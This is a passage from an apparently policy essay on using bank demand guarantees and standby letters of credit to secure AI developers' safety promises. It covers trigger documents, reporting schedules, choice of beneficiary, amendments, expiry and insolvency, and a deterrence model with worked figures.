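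New York's public list of registered developers is easier to use, but a developer on it may still have published no safety report. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened a portal through which large developers must register by 1 January 2027. If a developer is missing from the list, it has probably failed to register.

A printout of the list would also make a poor trigger document. Under ISP98, if a standby calls for a government document without giving more detail, the document must appear to come from a government agency, have a suitable title, and be signed, dated and certified by an official. The state could refuse to certify anything or take months to do so, and the guarantee might expire while the trust waited.

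New York could solve this if its new AI office collected transparency reports and issued dated receipts, because its staff could then certify that a report had not arrived. The act lets the office consider further reporting and publication rules, including one that would require developers to send it their safety frameworks. The EU's AI Office is closer to being able to certify a missing report because it already receives full model reports, but a trust would still need the office to agree to issue certificates.

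Until a regulator agrees, the parties could hire their own registrar, perhaps a university library or an escrow company. The developer would publish its report and send the registrar a copy by the deadline. The registrar would agree in advance to sign a certificate the next business day that states whether the report had arrived and whether the same file was on the developer's website. A certificate of non-filing would be an ordinary third-party document, much like the auditor's certificate of a failed safeguard.

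### The developer takes the report to the bank

The parties can also avoid having to prove that a report is missing by requiring the developer to present it to the bank by a fixed date. If the developer does not, the trust can claim payment starting the next day by presenting only a demand and supporting statement.

URDG 758 allows for this. Its definition of "presentation" covers documents that end a guarantee or change its amount, as well as demands for payment, and the applicant may present them. The design combines four of its articles:

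- **Article 2** lets a guarantee expire on an event, and treats the event as having happened when someone presents the document that the guarantee names.
- **Article 4(c)** lets the guarantee set a later date from which the beneficiary may demand payment.
- **Article 13** lets the amount fall on a stated date, or when someone presents a named document.
- **Article 25** deducts those reductions from the amount payable, and ends the guarantee when it expires or when nothing remains payable.

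Presenting a report can be the expiry event, which ends the whole guarantee, if the guarantee secures only that report. If the guarantee also secures other promises, presenting the report should only reduce its amount.

Suppose the developer and the trust reserve $20 million of the $100 million for four half-yearly safety reports, at $5 million each. The remaining $80 million secures the safeguards. If the bank is in New York, the dates for the first report might be as follows.

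| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2027 | The bank issues the guarantee and can no longer withdraw it |
| Until 30 June 2028 | The developer may present the first report, which reduces the guarantee by $5 million |
| From 1 July 2028 | The trust may demand the $5 million if it is still available |
| 3 July 2028 | The trust presents its demand on the first business day |
| 11 July 2028 | The bank must have decided whether the demand complies, since it closes for the 4 July holiday and the weekend |
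| 31 July 2028 | The trust's last day to demand the $5 million, after which any unclaimed part lapses |

If the developer presents all four reports on time, the guarantee falls to

$100 million − (4 × $5 million) = $80 million.

If the developer misses the first report and the trust collects, the guarantee falls by the same $5 million, but the developer has to reimburse the bank.

Each report needs its own amount and dates. If the guarantee made the whole $20 million available from 1 July, $15 million would remain after the developer presented its first report. The trust might then claim all of it before the other three reports were due. Four separate guarantees would remove this risk but would mean more paperwork and probably higher fees.

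Under Article 3, "until" and "from" both include the stated date. If the developer could present its report until 30 June and the trust could demand payment from 30 June, both could act on that day.

Weekend deadlines are another risk. The second report would be due on 31 December 2028, a Sunday. URDG 758 moves a guarantee's expiry date to the next business day if the bank is closed that day. That rule doesn't cover the developer's deadline for reducing the amount, so the developer might have to deliver the report by Friday 29 December or lose $5 million. The parties can avoid this problem by choosing business days or writing their own extension.

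The developer also needs to know whether the bank has accepted its report. The bank's five-day limit and its duty to list every defect apply only to demands for payment. If the developer presented a defective report on 20 June, the bank would have no deadline for pointing out the defects, and the developer might learn of them only after the trust had demanded payment. The guarantee should require the bank to accept the report or list its defects within, say, three business days. The developer could then correct the report before 30 June if it had filed early enough.

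The trust still has to state how the developer broke the underlying agreement. Suppose the developer published its report on time but an employee sent the bank's copy to the wrong branch. If the agreement required only publication, the developer would not have broken it, and the trust could not honestly sign its statement. If the agreement also required delivery to the bank, the trust could claim $5 million for a clerical error. The developer could reasonably ask for a week's grace after a written reminder. The guarantee would then have to set its dates a week later too, because the bank would not know about a grace period in the agreement.

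### What counts as the bank's own knowledge?

The clause could be more direct: "The trust may demand $5 million if the developer has not presented its report by 30 June." Under URDG 758, the bank may not be able to rely on its own knowledge of whether the report arrived, even though its staff would have received it.

The sentence names no document that would show the report had not arrived. The bank could still check the condition against its own records, but Article 2 limits these to account entries that identify the guarantee, which excludes a log of incoming mail. Read literally, the rules would require the bank to disregard the condition, and the trust could then demand $5 million even if the developer had filed on time.

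A court might resist that result, because the rules plainly expect applicants to present documents. The dated schedule avoids this argument. It lets the trust demand payment from a set date and reduces the amount when a document is presented, and the rules expressly permit both.

The same definition could hurt a developer whose guarantee "expires when the developer publishes its safety report". If the clause names no document, the event counts only when the bank can determine it from its account entries. Even if the developer published on time and the bank read the report online, the guarantee would continue until its expiry date. If it had no expiry date, the default three-year limit might not apply, because that limit covers only guarantees that state neither an expiry date nor an expiry event.

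(In theory, the registrar could pay $1 into an account at the bank whenever a report appeared, quoting the guarantee's reference number. The bank's own records would then show the event. A signed certificate does the same job and is less likely to puzzle a judge.)

Rule 4.11 of ISP98 is wider and covers anything the issuer can determine from its own records or "within the issuer's normal operations", including when, where and how documents reach it. The direct sentence should work in a standby, because the bank can determine from its normal operations that no report arrived by 30 June. The parties should also state expressly that the amount will decrease by "automatic amendment". Otherwise, a decrease generally requires the beneficiary's consent, so the trust could refuse a reduction after the developer had filed its report.

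Even ISP98 probably does not let a bank check a website. The rule's examples of a bank's normal operations all concern the bank's own dealings, except for amounts it can calculate from a published index. The list is not exhaustive, so someone could argue that looking up a web page is also a normal operation for a modern bank. However, an ICC commentary on these conditions explains that a bank may examine a document that states certain facts, but could not undertake to determine those facts itself without departing from the independence principle.

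A trust might also name New York's list of registered developers as an "index" in the guarantee, but it would be risky to stake $5 million on that reading. URDG 758 lets a bank consult an index named in the guarantee and does not define the term. ISP98's example of an index is published interest rates, and bankers would probably expect something similar under URDG 758.

UCP 600 is the least suitable of the three rulebooks, because its rule on non-documentary conditions has no exception for the bank's own records. Zhang finds in *Disregarding non-documentary conditions in letters of credit* that the rule still has no consistent interpretation or precise scope after two decades.

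### Proving that the developer released a model

Fixed dates suit a developer that reports regularly, as Anthropic now promises to do. They work less well for SB 53, where the duty to report begins when a developer releases a model. The bank does not know when that happens or whether a report is online.

Suppose the guarantee pays "if the developer deploys a new model without publishing a safety report", and the only certificate it requires is one stating that no report appeared. No required document shows that the developer deployed a model, so under URDG 758 the bank disregards that part of the condition. The certificate would be accurate even if the model were still in training. The trust would also have to allege a breach in its supporting statement, but the guarantee would no longer require that breach to involve a deployment.

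The guarantee should therefore require a second document that proves the model was released. This could be a printout of the developer's online announcement, but a notary's certificate would be harder to fake. The notary could open an ordinary customer account, send the model a message, and certify the date and the model name shown on the screen. This requires no technical skill and would prove that an outsider could use the model.

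The name on the screen must match the guarantee, so the parties need to decide in advance which releases count. A notary can check whether a release fits the wording "any model offered to the public under a new name or version number." That wording also covers previews, including those the developer calls experimental. SB 53's phrase "substantially modified version" would be much harder to apply, because an outsider usually cannot tell how much an update has changed a model. The law also requires each large developer to describe in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial enough to need a new report.

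The narrower wording would not cover a major update released under an old name. A trust that wanted to include such updates could ask the auditor to certify them, but this would cost more and leave more room for argument.

Alternatively, the developer could present either a safety report or a statement that it had released no new model since the previous date on each fixed date. Neither the trust nor the bank would then have to prove a release. But the developer could reduce its guarantee by $5 million with a false statement, and the trust would have to sue for money that the bank had previously secured. An auditor or notary should therefore sign the statement instead of the developer.

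This schedule could also delay public reporting. A developer that released a model on 2 January could wait until 30 June to report on it without risking any money, although SB 53 would require the report on the day of release. To secure prompt publication, the parties would have to accept the extra document that proves the release.

### Would an empty report be enough?

Once $5 million depends on presenting a "safety report", the developer has a reason to present something with that title, however little it contains. Unless the guarantee specifies the contents, Article 19(c) of URDG 758 only requires the report to appear to serve its purpose, the same low standard that applies to an unspecified audit certificate.

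An examiner should reject a blank page headed "Safety Report", because it has no content that could fulfil any function, but might well accept two pages of marketing with a paragraph on the company's commitment to safety. The examiner would probably also accept the basic transparency report that SB 53 requires of smaller developers, which can satisfy the law without mentioning any risks. Someone with no knowledge of AI would have little reason to reject a document that state law recognizes.

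The standard has the opposite effect when the trust certifies that a report is missing. If the developer has published two vague pages, the trust must decide before signing whether they count as a report. The developer would avoid payment if an honest trust declined to sign, as it might. A more aggressive trust might sign and be paid, and the developer would then have to argue in court that its two pages were a report.

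Both sides therefore benefit if the guarantee specifies what the report must contain. They could copy SB 53's requirement that large developers provide four summaries, but a developer could meet that requirement with one sentence under each heading. A California State Assembly analysis described the law as taking "a very light-touch approach", so its list is a modest minimum.

A list of results would be harder to evade. The guarantee could name five safety tests and require the report to give the date and score for each. The examiner would look for

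5 × 2 = 10

entries, and would not need to know whether a score was good or bad. The developer could still choose easy tests when it negotiated the bond. It could also publish terrible scores and keep its $5 million, because this part of the guarantee secures disclosure rather than safety.

The guarantee needs a separate rule for redactions, which SB 53 and the Illinois law allow on much the same grounds. If the report gives a score as "[redacted]", the bank cannot tell from the statute whether the entry is complete. The guarantee could treat every redacted score as missing, but that might push the developer to publish dangerous information. It would be safer to accept a redacted score if the auditor certified that it had seen the original.

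A developer could give the bank a full report but never publish it. The guarantee should therefore also require a certificate from the registrar that the same file was on the developer's public website by the deadline. The trust should not sign this certificate, because it could keep its claim to the $5 million by refusing.

With this addition, the developer could lose $5 million after publishing a good report if the registrar closed or forgot to sign. If the registrar instead had to certify non-filing, the same failure would leave the trust unable to collect after a real breach. The developer is probably better placed to bear this risk, since it can publish early and follow up with the registrar well before the deadline. It should still insist on a named substitute for the registrar.

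## Who would hold the guarantee, and how could it stay in force?

An auditor or registrar can sign a certificate, but only the beneficiary can demand the money. A developer therefore escapes payment if the beneficiary makes no demand, signs away its rights or lets the guarantee expire. The developer must also have made a promise to the beneficiary, and a published safety framework may not count as one.

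### A promise owed to someone

The trust's supporting statement has to describe how the developer breached its obligations under the underlying relationship, which is normally an agreement between the developer and the trust. A framework on a website is addressed to everyone, and the developer may call parts of it nonbinding, so a trust relying on it alone would struggle to say what the developer owed the trust.

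The bank would probably not notice if the developer had never promised the trust anything. According to ICC's *URDG 758 in operation*, if a guarantee doesn't identify an underlying relationship, either the beneficiary cannot write a proper statement of breach, or it writes one anyway and the bank pays, even if the applicant protests that the alleged breach concerns some other contract. The trust might then collect $100 million and lose it in court because there was no underlying promise.

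A statute can supply the missing obligation, although ICC's *A commentary on URDG 758* notes that the underlying relationship is almost always a contract. Illinois requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a guarantee in the state's favor could secure that duty. A private trust could not easily rely on the same law because it gives private parties no right to sue.

The trust therefore needs its own agreement. English law enforces a promise made by deed, a formal signed document, even if the promisor receives nothing for it. American courts usually look for something in return, which the trust could provide by promising to keep the audit evidence confidential.

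The guarantee should then identify that agreement by title and date. The ICC gives the example of an exporter who has two contracts with the same importer, only one of them guaranteed. If the exporter defaults on the unguaranteed contract, the importer may be tempted to claim under the guarantee anyway. In the ICC's experience, beneficiaries are less likely to make false statements when they have to name the contract. A safety trust might face the same temptation if the developer had also promised it a research grant and failed to pay.

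### Four possible beneficiaries

Nobody has yet held a guarantee of this kind, so the comparison below rests on each beneficiary's incentives.

| Beneficiary | Would it demand payment when entitled? | What would it gain from a wrongful demand? | Who could press it to stay silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Probably, if the law requires it to | Little, if the money goes to the treasury | Elected officials, and the developer through them |
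| Independent trust | Probably, if its rules require it to and it can afford a lawsuit | Up to $100 million, if it keeps the money | The developer, if it funds the trust or picks the trustees; the government, through charity or tax law |
| Customer group | Doubtful, while its members depend on the model | Cash, or leverage in a dispute over prices | The developer, through prices and access |
| Rival developer | Probably, unless the two companies have a deal | Cash and damage to a competitor | The developer, by offering something in return |

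A regulator has the strongest legal basis for holding the guarantee, and its officials don't personally profit from demanding payment. But the government may want the developer to succeed. If it used the model for defense work, or feared falling behind another country, it could ask the regulator to wait for more evidence. If the regulator waited until the guarantee expired, the developer would avoid payment without anyone having formally decided to excuse it. American courts are generally reluctant to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, so legislation should say that the regulator "must", not "may", demand payment on receiving the certificate.

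Customers at least have contracts with the developer, but many would have little reason to act. If 1,000 business customers shared the $100 million equally, each would receive

$100 million ÷ 1,000 = $100,000,

and a company that had built its products on the model could easily lose more than that if the developer raised its prices. Some customers may even have found the model more useful with the safeguard off. A guarantee in favor of "all business customers of Model M" would also be awkward for the bank. The ICC regards guarantees for an unnamed class as poor practice and recommends appointing an agent or trustee to represent the class. The customers would then need a trustee anyway.

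A rival developer would be more useful as a source of evidence than as the holder of the guarantee. It has the expertise to understand an audit finding and a strong incentive to act on it, but it would also gain from a false accusation. Sending the money elsewhere would remove only part of that gain, because its competitor would still lose $100 million. The rival might also agree not to make a demand in exchange for a cheap license to the competitor's technology. If two developers held guarantees against each other, each could deter the other's demand by threatening its own. Competition lawyers would also worry about an agreement under which one company pays another after releasing a product in the wrong way. The agreement could instead let anyone, including competitors, send information to the auditor.

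For a voluntary bond, an independent trust looks like the best choice, because its founders can write rules to guard against most of these problems. The first rules should cover its budget and appointments, since a trust is not independent if it relies on the developer for money every year or if the developer can replace its trustees. The developer could pay the running costs for the whole term at the start, and outside bodies such as universities could appoint the trustees.

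### A duty to demand payment

Even independent trustees may hesitate to demand payment. A demand for $100 million would probably bring a lawsuit and hostile publicity, while the trustees would face no penalty for doing nothing. The trust's rules should therefore require them to present the documents within, say, ten business days of receiving the auditor's certificate.

This duty can't be absolute, because the trustees have to sign the supporting statement and should not sign one they believe is false. The rules could allow them to withhold a demand only if a majority published its reasons for believing the certificate was wrong. A trustee who merely felt uneasy would then have to vote to make the demand or defend the refusal in public.

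Someone must also be able to enforce the trustees' duty. State attorneys general usually supervise charitable trusts in the United States, but they may face the same political pressure as a regulator. The trust's rules could also give a second organization, a "protector", the right to ask a court to order the trustees to act. A court order might take months, so the trustees' deadline should fall well before the guarantee expires. The trust would also need enough money set aside to defend a demand in court, or the developer could deter the trustees with the threat of legal costs alone.

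A trust that fails to demand payment is hard to replace. Under Article 33 of the ICC rules, a beneficiary can transfer a guarantee only if the text calls it "transferable" and the bank consents. The old beneficiary must also sign a statement that the new one has taken over the old one's rights and obligations in the underlying relationship. The ICC explains that the guarantee can name the successor and record the bank's consent in advance. But the existing beneficiary still has to request the transfer, so a trust that refused to demand payment could also refuse to request its own replacement. The parties can't avoid this by amending the guarantee, because the ICC does not treat a change of beneficiary as an amendment.

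A simpler approach is to keep the same beneficiary and replace the people who run it. If the beneficiary is a nonprofit corporation, the protector could have the power to remove its directors when they miss the deadline. The new directors would sign the demand in the corporation's name, so the guarantee would not have to change.

The developer could also give two trusts a $50 million guarantee each. Suppose each trust has a 20% chance of staying silent after a real breach. If their decisions are independent, the chance that neither makes a demand is

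0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%,

compared with 20% for a single trust. The expected payment is $80 million either way, but the developer is much less likely to escape entirely. Government pressure could silence both trusts at once, in which case the second would add little. Two trusts also mean two bodies that might make a mistaken demand.

### Where the money goes

The trust decides whether to demand payment, so it should not be able to spend the money. The ICC's rules make this separation fairly easy, because a beneficiary may assign the proceeds of a guarantee to someone else. According to the ICC, the person who receives the proceeds does not become a party to the guarantee and can't make a demand or accept an amendment. The trust would keep those powers, and the money would go to a hospital charity, for example.

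The bank has to pay the charity directly only if it has agreed to, so the trust should get that agreement when the bank issues the guarantee. Otherwise the money might pass through the trust's account, where the trust's creditors could perhaps reach it.

The charity should not receive the money at once, because the developer may prove that the demand was wrongful. The trust could assign the proceeds to an escrow agent, a neutral company that holds money for others. The agent would pay either the charity or the developer once the developer's deadline to challenge the demand had passed or a court had ruled. This would also protect the developer if the trust became insolvent during the lawsuit.

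The choice of charity affects how much the developer really loses. Suppose the developer already gives an AI safety research fund $25 million a year, and the guarantee pays $100 million to the same fund. The developer could stop its donations for

$100 million ÷ $25 million = 4 years

and recover the whole penalty, ignoring interest and tax. The final recipient should therefore be one that the developer does not already support and would not otherwise want to. It should also have no say in appointing the trustees, or it might press them to make a demand.

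### Amendments and releases

The developer and its bank cannot weaken the guarantee by themselves. Suppose the developer asks the bank to reduce it from $100 million to $60 million, and the bank issues an amendment. Under Article 11, the amendment does not bind the trust until the trust accepts it. The trust can ignore the amendment even if it includes a clause that the reduction will take effect unless the trust objects within 30 days, because such a clause has no effect under the rules.

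If the trust later demands the full $100 million, it rejects the amendment and the bank must pay under the original terms. A demand for $50 million would comply with both the original and the amended terms, so by making it the trust would neither accept nor reject the reduction.

The trust may have privately agreed with the developer to accept the lower amount. The ICC explains that, between the trust and the bank, this agreement does not count as acceptance unless the guarantee records it. Without that record, the trust could still collect $100 million, and the developer would have to sue the trust for breaking their agreement.

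These rules offer no protection if the trust and the developer act together. The trust can accept a reduction or sign a release. Under Article 25, a signed release ends the guarantee when the bank receives it, and a partial release lowers the amount. The bank must tell the developer that the guarantee has ended, but the rules don't require it to tell the auditor, the charity or the public. A trust under pressure could therefore give up $100 million of security with one signature, and outsiders might not find out.

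The release must at least be explicit. In one of the ICC's examples, an applicant settles a dispute with the beneficiary, gets the original guarantee document back and hands it to the bank. The guarantee stays in force because the beneficiary never signed a release. If the beneficiary has a demand pending and doesn't withdraw it, the bank must still pay.

The rules let a guarantee modify most of their provisions, so as a safeguard it could state that no release, reduction or early expiry takes effect without the protector's signature as well as the trust's. The bank would only have to check for a second signature, which fits its role of examining documents. The protector could not block a demand, so this would avoid the problem that arises when an applicant must countersign the trigger document. The trust's rules could also require it to announce any proposed release 30 days in advance.

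### When the guarantee runs out

Most guarantees end on a stated date. If a guarantee states neither an expiry date nor an expiry event, Article 25 ends it three years after the bank issued it. Without either, a guarantee issued on 15 December 2027 to secure a promise lasting until the end of 2032 would leave the last two years uncovered.

The ICC introduced the three-year limit to end open-ended guarantees, which a beneficiary could use to win concessions from the applicant. Article 25 also provides that a guarantee ends when it expires, even if the beneficiary keeps the document. That provision responds to some state-owned buyers in the 1970s, who insisted that guarantees remain valid until the buyers formally released them, whatever the stated expiry date.

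A fixed expiry date is safer for both sides than an expiry event, which can make a guarantee last longer or shorter than they expect. A guarantee that ends when someone presents a named certificate may continue indefinitely if nobody presents it, subject only to legal time limits on claims. If a guarantee ends "when the developer retires Model M" and names no document, the ICC treats the event as unstated, because the bank's account records would not show it. If the guarantee also has no expiry date, the three-year limit applies.

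A trust that misses the expiry date has few options. The ICC regards an "amendment" that revives an expired guarantee as a new guarantee, and warns that the developer's collateral for the old one may not cover it. The bank would therefore want new collateral, which the developer would have no reason to provide.

Under the rules, a guarantee continues for another 30 calendar days if an event beyond the bank's control interrupts its guarantee business when the guarantee expires, and so prevents presentation. The ICC says that a failure of the bank's computers and their backups could qualify. The trust would get no extension for a similar failure of its own systems. When a volcanic eruption in Iceland stopped European flights in April 2010, beneficiaries whose couriers could not deliver their documents got no extra time under this rule.

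### Extend or pay

A beneficiary that believes it is entitled to payment can ask the bank either to extend the guarantee or to pay. The ICC cites research in several banks' guarantee departments that found up to 90% of demands take this form. For example, a building owner may prefer to have the contractor fix the defects while the guarantee stays in force.

Suppose the trust presents its documents on 17 June 2030 and offers to accept a one-year extension instead of $100 million. If the documents comply, the bank can either pay at once or suspend payment under Article 23 for up to 30 calendar days, until 17 July, while the developer and the trust negotiate. If the bank grants the extension within that time, the demand lapses. Otherwise, the bank must pay without a further demand, even though the guarantee expired during the negotiations. The trust earns no interest while it waits. The bank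 can refuse to extend even if both the developer and the trust want it to, because an extension would prolong the bank's risk.

This procedure is of limited use to a safety trust because an extend-or-pay demand must satisfy every requirement of an ordinary demand, including the auditor's certificate and the supporting statement. If the auditor is still examining the logs in June and the trust only suspects a breach, it cannot use the procedure to get more time.

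The trust would do better to write an extension into the guarantee at the start. For example, the expiry date could move six months later if, before 30 June, the auditor presented a signed notice that its work was unfinished. The extension would then take effect without a new negotiation.

Extend-or-pay also lets timid trustees avoid collecting on a proven breach by repeatedly accepting another year of cover. If the bond is meant to penalize past breaches, the trust's rules should allow an extension only in narrow circumstances, such as a serious dispute about whether the auditor tested the right model.

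### Automatic renewal

Banks may be reluctant to commit $100 million for many years at once. A guarantee can instead last one year and renew automatically unless the bank gives notice, as letters of credit for American waste sites do. The ICC says such "evergreen" clauses carry risks and does not recommend them, although it accepts that they work without new consent from the beneficiary. An applicant may end up paying for a guarantee it assumed had ended.

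A bank's refusal to renew the guarantee does not normally entitle the trust to demand payment, because the demand-guarantee rules normally require the trust to allege a breach by the developer. The underlying agreement should therefore require the developer to provide an equivalent guarantee at least 60 days before the old one expires. If the developer fails to do so, the trust can truthfully allege a breach.

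The guarantee must also let the trust demand payment on that statement alone, because the auditor would have no safeguard failure to certify. As with a waste site, the money should go into a holding account. The developer would get it back at the end of the term if it kept its promise, or earlier if it found another bank.

### Which version of the framework?

A guarantee can remain in force for its full term even after the developer has removed the obligation it secures. Suppose the underlying agreement requires the developer to "comply with its safety framework", and the framework includes a filter for biological-weapons questions. The developer publishes a new version without the filter and switches the filter off the next day.

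The auditor could still certify that the filter was off, since the filter would still be on the list of safeguards attached to the guarantee. But the trust could not honestly state that the developer had broken the agreement, because the framework no longer required the filter. If the trust demanded payment anyway, the developer could probably recover the money afterwards, and might persuade a court to block the payment for fraud.

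The agreement should instead refer to a dated version of the framework and attach a copy. Better still, it should set out in full the few promises that the guarantee secures, so that nobody has to decide which parts of a long policy are binding. The developer could then revise its public framework, but would owe the trust the same safeguards until the agreement ended.

Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026, and a developer might reasonably object to a promise that it can't update. A filter that works well in 2028 may be obsolete a year later, and the developer should not lose $100 million for replacing it with a better one. The agreement could allow a replacement if the auditor certifies that it protects at least as well as the original and the trust consents in writing. The protector should countersign here too, because consenting to a weaker replacement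 would be a quiet way to release the developer from its promise.

The guarantee has to allow for these changes. If the parties replaced safeguard 3 in their agreement but did not amend the guarantee, the auditor might have no suitable certificate to sign when the new filter failed. They could ask the bank for an amendment each time, but the bank does not have to issue one. It would be easier to define safeguard 3 from the start as the original filter "or any replacement approved in a certificate by Firm A". The trust would present the approval certificate with its other documents, and the bank would not need to know how either filter worked.

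### If the developer becomes insolvent

The bank must still pay if the developer goes bankrupt. American bankruptcy courts have generally let beneficiaries collect under letters of credit, because the bank pays with its own money rather than the debtor's.

A customer's financial trouble can still change how the bank behaves. The ICC notes that a bank facing an extend-or-pay demand may prefer to pay immediately while a weak customer can still reimburse it. Once the customer is insolvent, the bank may instead extend the guarantee without the customer's authority, hoping that nobody will demand payment later. A trust that wanted cash should therefore demand payment without offering the option to extend.

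A sale of the model is a more serious problem. Suppose an insolvent developer sells Model M to another company, which turns off the safeguards. The guarantee covers the original developer's obligations, and the buyer never promised the trust anything. Even if the buyer let the auditor in and the auditor found the safeguards off, the trust could not allege a breach by the original developer.

The agreement could prohibit the developer from selling or licensing the model unless the buyer first takes over the safety promise and provides its own guarantee. Selling without meeting these conditions would itself be a breach. As with a failure to renew, the guarantee would have to list a document for this case, perhaps a copy of the sale notice filed in the bankruptcy court. The payment would not restore the safeguards, and the insolvent developer might not care about it. But its bank would care,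 and if the bank held the model as collateral, it might insist that any buyer accept the conditions.

### If the bank becomes insolvent

If the bank fails, the trust has a claim against the bank's remaining assets but can't collect $100 million from the developer unless the trust can prove a breach. The agreement should require the developer to replace the bank within 30 days if the bank's credit rating falls below an agreed level. If the developer doesn't, the trust could demand payment into the holding account while the bank can still pay. A rating can fall too late to help, so the developer should also choose a bank with little exposure to AI companies.

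For a sum this large, the parties could spread the risk among five banks, each issuing a $20 million guarantee. If one bank failed, the trust would lose a fifth of its security. But the trust would have to present five sets of documents, and a mistake repeated in all five could defeat the whole claim.

A single bank might instead issue the full guarantee and sell shares of the risk to four others. The trust would then present only one set of documents, but it would not have the same protection. The ICC explains that the other banks have a relationship only with the issuing bank, so the trust could not claim from them if the issuer failed. Two guarantees from a single bank's London and New York offices would not solve the problem either. The ICC's rules treat branches in different countries as separate entities for some purposes, but this does not protect a branch if the whole bank becomes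 insolvent.

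## Would such a bond deter breaches, and how often would it pay wrongly?

A bond gives a developer a reason to keep its promise only if breaking the promise makes payment much more likely. If a developer expects to lose the money half the time whatever it does, a bond of any size gives it no reason to comply. Deterrence therefore depends on how often the bank pays after a breach and how often it pays when there has been none.

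### When a breach is worth the money

Let *B* be the size of the bond, *s* the chance that the bank pays after a breach, and *f* the chance that it pays although the developer kept its promise. Let *g* be the developer's gain from a breach, such as the revenue from releasing a model early. A developer that breaks its promise expects to end up with *g* − *sB*. One that keeps its promise expects −*fB*, because it may lose the money anyway. Keeping the promise is the better choice when

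−*fB* > *g* − *sB*, or equivalently *g* < *B*(*s* − *f*).

Polinsky and Shavell (2008) apply the same reasoning to fines in *law, public enforcement of*, an entry in a dictionary of economics. Both kinds of error weaken deterrence, because missed breaches reduce the expected penalty for breaking the promise and wrongful payments reduce the benefit of keeping it. With a $1 billion bond, a change of one percentage point in either *s* or *f* shifts the largest gain that the bond can deter by $10 million. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe this equal treatment of the two errors as the standard result.

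The errors hurt different parties. Wrongful payments fall on developers that kept their promises, and a developer can decline to offer a bond. Polinsky and Shavell similarly argue that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in worthwhile activities.

The inequality makes the strong assumptions that the developer cares only about money and treats a 1% risk of losing $1 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $10 million. It also assumes that the developer knows *s* and *f* and cannot change them, that payment is final, and that a breach brings no fine, lawsuit or loss of customers. Finally, it treats the company as one person, but an engineer who switches off a filter to meet a launch date does not personally lose $1 billion. The bond works only if managers make sure that such employees care about it.

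### Three triggers and $1 billion

The probabilities below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. The bond here is $1 billion. With the $100 million guarantee from the earlier example, every threshold would be a tenth as large.

Suppose first that the bond pays on an auditor's finding. The auditor has a 50% chance of detecting a breach. If it does, there is a 60% chance that it states the breach in the words the guarantee requires, and then a 90% chance that the trust presents its papers in time. This gives

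*s* = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27.

If *f* is 0.02, the bond deters gains below

$1 billion × (0.27 − 0.02) = $250 million.

A missing safety report is much easier to spot. With *s* at 0.9 and the same *f*, the bond deters gains below $880 million.

The alternative is an adjudicated bond, which pays only after a court or tribunal has found a breach. Suppose that *s* is 0.4 and *f* is 0.01, but the developer keeps its money for three years while the case goes on. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the bond deters gains below

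$1 billion × (0.4 − 0.01) ÷ 1.10³ ≈ $293 million.

On these numbers, the slow bond deters more than the audit trigger, which fails to pay for four in ten detected breaches because the wording is unsuitable. A short certificate with fixed wording might raise the chance of suitable wording from 0.6 to 0.9, which would raise *s* to 0.405 and the threshold to $385 million. The audit trigger deters more than the slow bond once that chance passes about 0.7.

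| Trigger | *s* | *f* | Deters gains below | Expected loss for a developer that keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit finding, loose wording | 0.27 | 0.02 | $250 million | $20 million |
| Audit finding, fixed wording | 0.405 | 0.02 | $385 million | $20 million |
| Missing report | 0.9 | 0.02 | $880 million | $20 million |
| Adjudicated breach, paid after three years | 0.4 | 0.01 | $293 million | $7.5 million |

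The better audit trigger deters larger gains because it pays sooner. If the tribunal also awarded interest at 10% a year, the developer would save nothing by waiting, and the adjudicated bond would deter gains up to $390 million, slightly more than the audit trigger does.

Making the certificate vaguer, so that almost any criticism counted, would be a bad way to improve *s*. With *s* at 0.405, the audit trigger would still match the three-year adjudicated bond if *f* rose to about 11%, but a developer that kept its promise would then expect to lose $112 million, and few developers would volunteer for that.

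The thresholds also hold only if the trust keeps the money after a real breach. If the developer could recover the money three years later without interest, it would lose only about a quarter of the money's value, and the $385 million would fall to about $96 million.

The $880 million figure for a missing report matters less than its size suggests, because a developer usually gains little by withholding one. The $5 million per report suggested earlier would deter gains of up to $4.4 million. That $4.4 million is probably more than the cost of writing the report, but the penalty would not make a developer publish test results that might delay a major launch.

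### How many payments would be mistakes?

A 2% chance of wrongful payment sounds low, but if most developers keep their promises, wrongful payments could still be a large share of the total. Suppose 100 developers post bonds with the better audit trigger and ten of them break their promises. On average the bank makes

10 × 0.405 = 4.05 correct payments and 90 × 0.02 = 1.8 wrongful ones,

so about 31% of payments are wrong. With the loose wording the share is 40%, and with the adjudicated bond it is about 18%.

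The share of payments that are wrongful rises as the bond deters more breaches. If only two of the 100 developers broke their promises, the bank would make 0.81 correct payments and 1.96 wrongful ones, so about 71% of payments would be wrongful. Anyone who judged the scheme by its payouts would call it a failure, although it had prevented most of the breaches. It makes more sense to watch *f*, which did not change here.

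Cutting *f* from 2% to 1% would add only $10 million to the deterrent, but it would halve the number of developers that lose $1 billion after doing nothing wrong. For a voluntary bond, protecting those developers is a better reason than deterrence to pay for a second check of the auditor's work.

### Fees and collateral

EPA's *RCRA Subtitle C Financial Assurance Instrument Fact Sheet* (2015) lists the typical price of a letter of credit for waste-site operators as 0.5% to 1.0% of the letter's value, depending on the operator's credit. A $1 billion letter would therefore cost $5 million to $10 million, presumably each year.

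Anthropic's borrowing terms suggest a similar range. On its $15 billion bank credit line, the company would pay 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate if it had an A credit rating and 1.25 points at BBB-, the lowest investment grade, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). Applied to $1 billion, these margins give $7.5 million to $12.5 million a year, though loan margins are only a rough guide to the fee for a standby.

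At the EPA's rates, a developer that kept a two-year promise might pay $10 million to $20 million in fees and expect to lose another $20 million to wrongful payment. The catastrophe bond that AI Frontiers describes would cost $100 million to $140 million a year for the same cover, because its investors, unlike a bank, bear the loss themselves. The developer pays the fee whether or not it keeps the promise, so the fee affects its decision to offer a bond but not its decision to keep the promise.

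Collateral could cost a weaker company far more. Banks often ask for cash or other assets as security for a letter of credit. For surety bonds, EPA reports that sureties usually require collateral of up to 100% of the face amount from small, financially weak companies. If a developer had to deposit $1 billion at 4% when it could have earned 10% by investing in its own business, the deposit would cost it

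$1 billion × (0.10 − 0.04) = $60 million a year.

Even Anthropic gave its banks guarantees and security for the $15 billion credit line. The banks will release them if two of the three main rating agencies give the company an investment-grade rating, but as of late October 2026 none had published one.

### Is $1 billion a lot?

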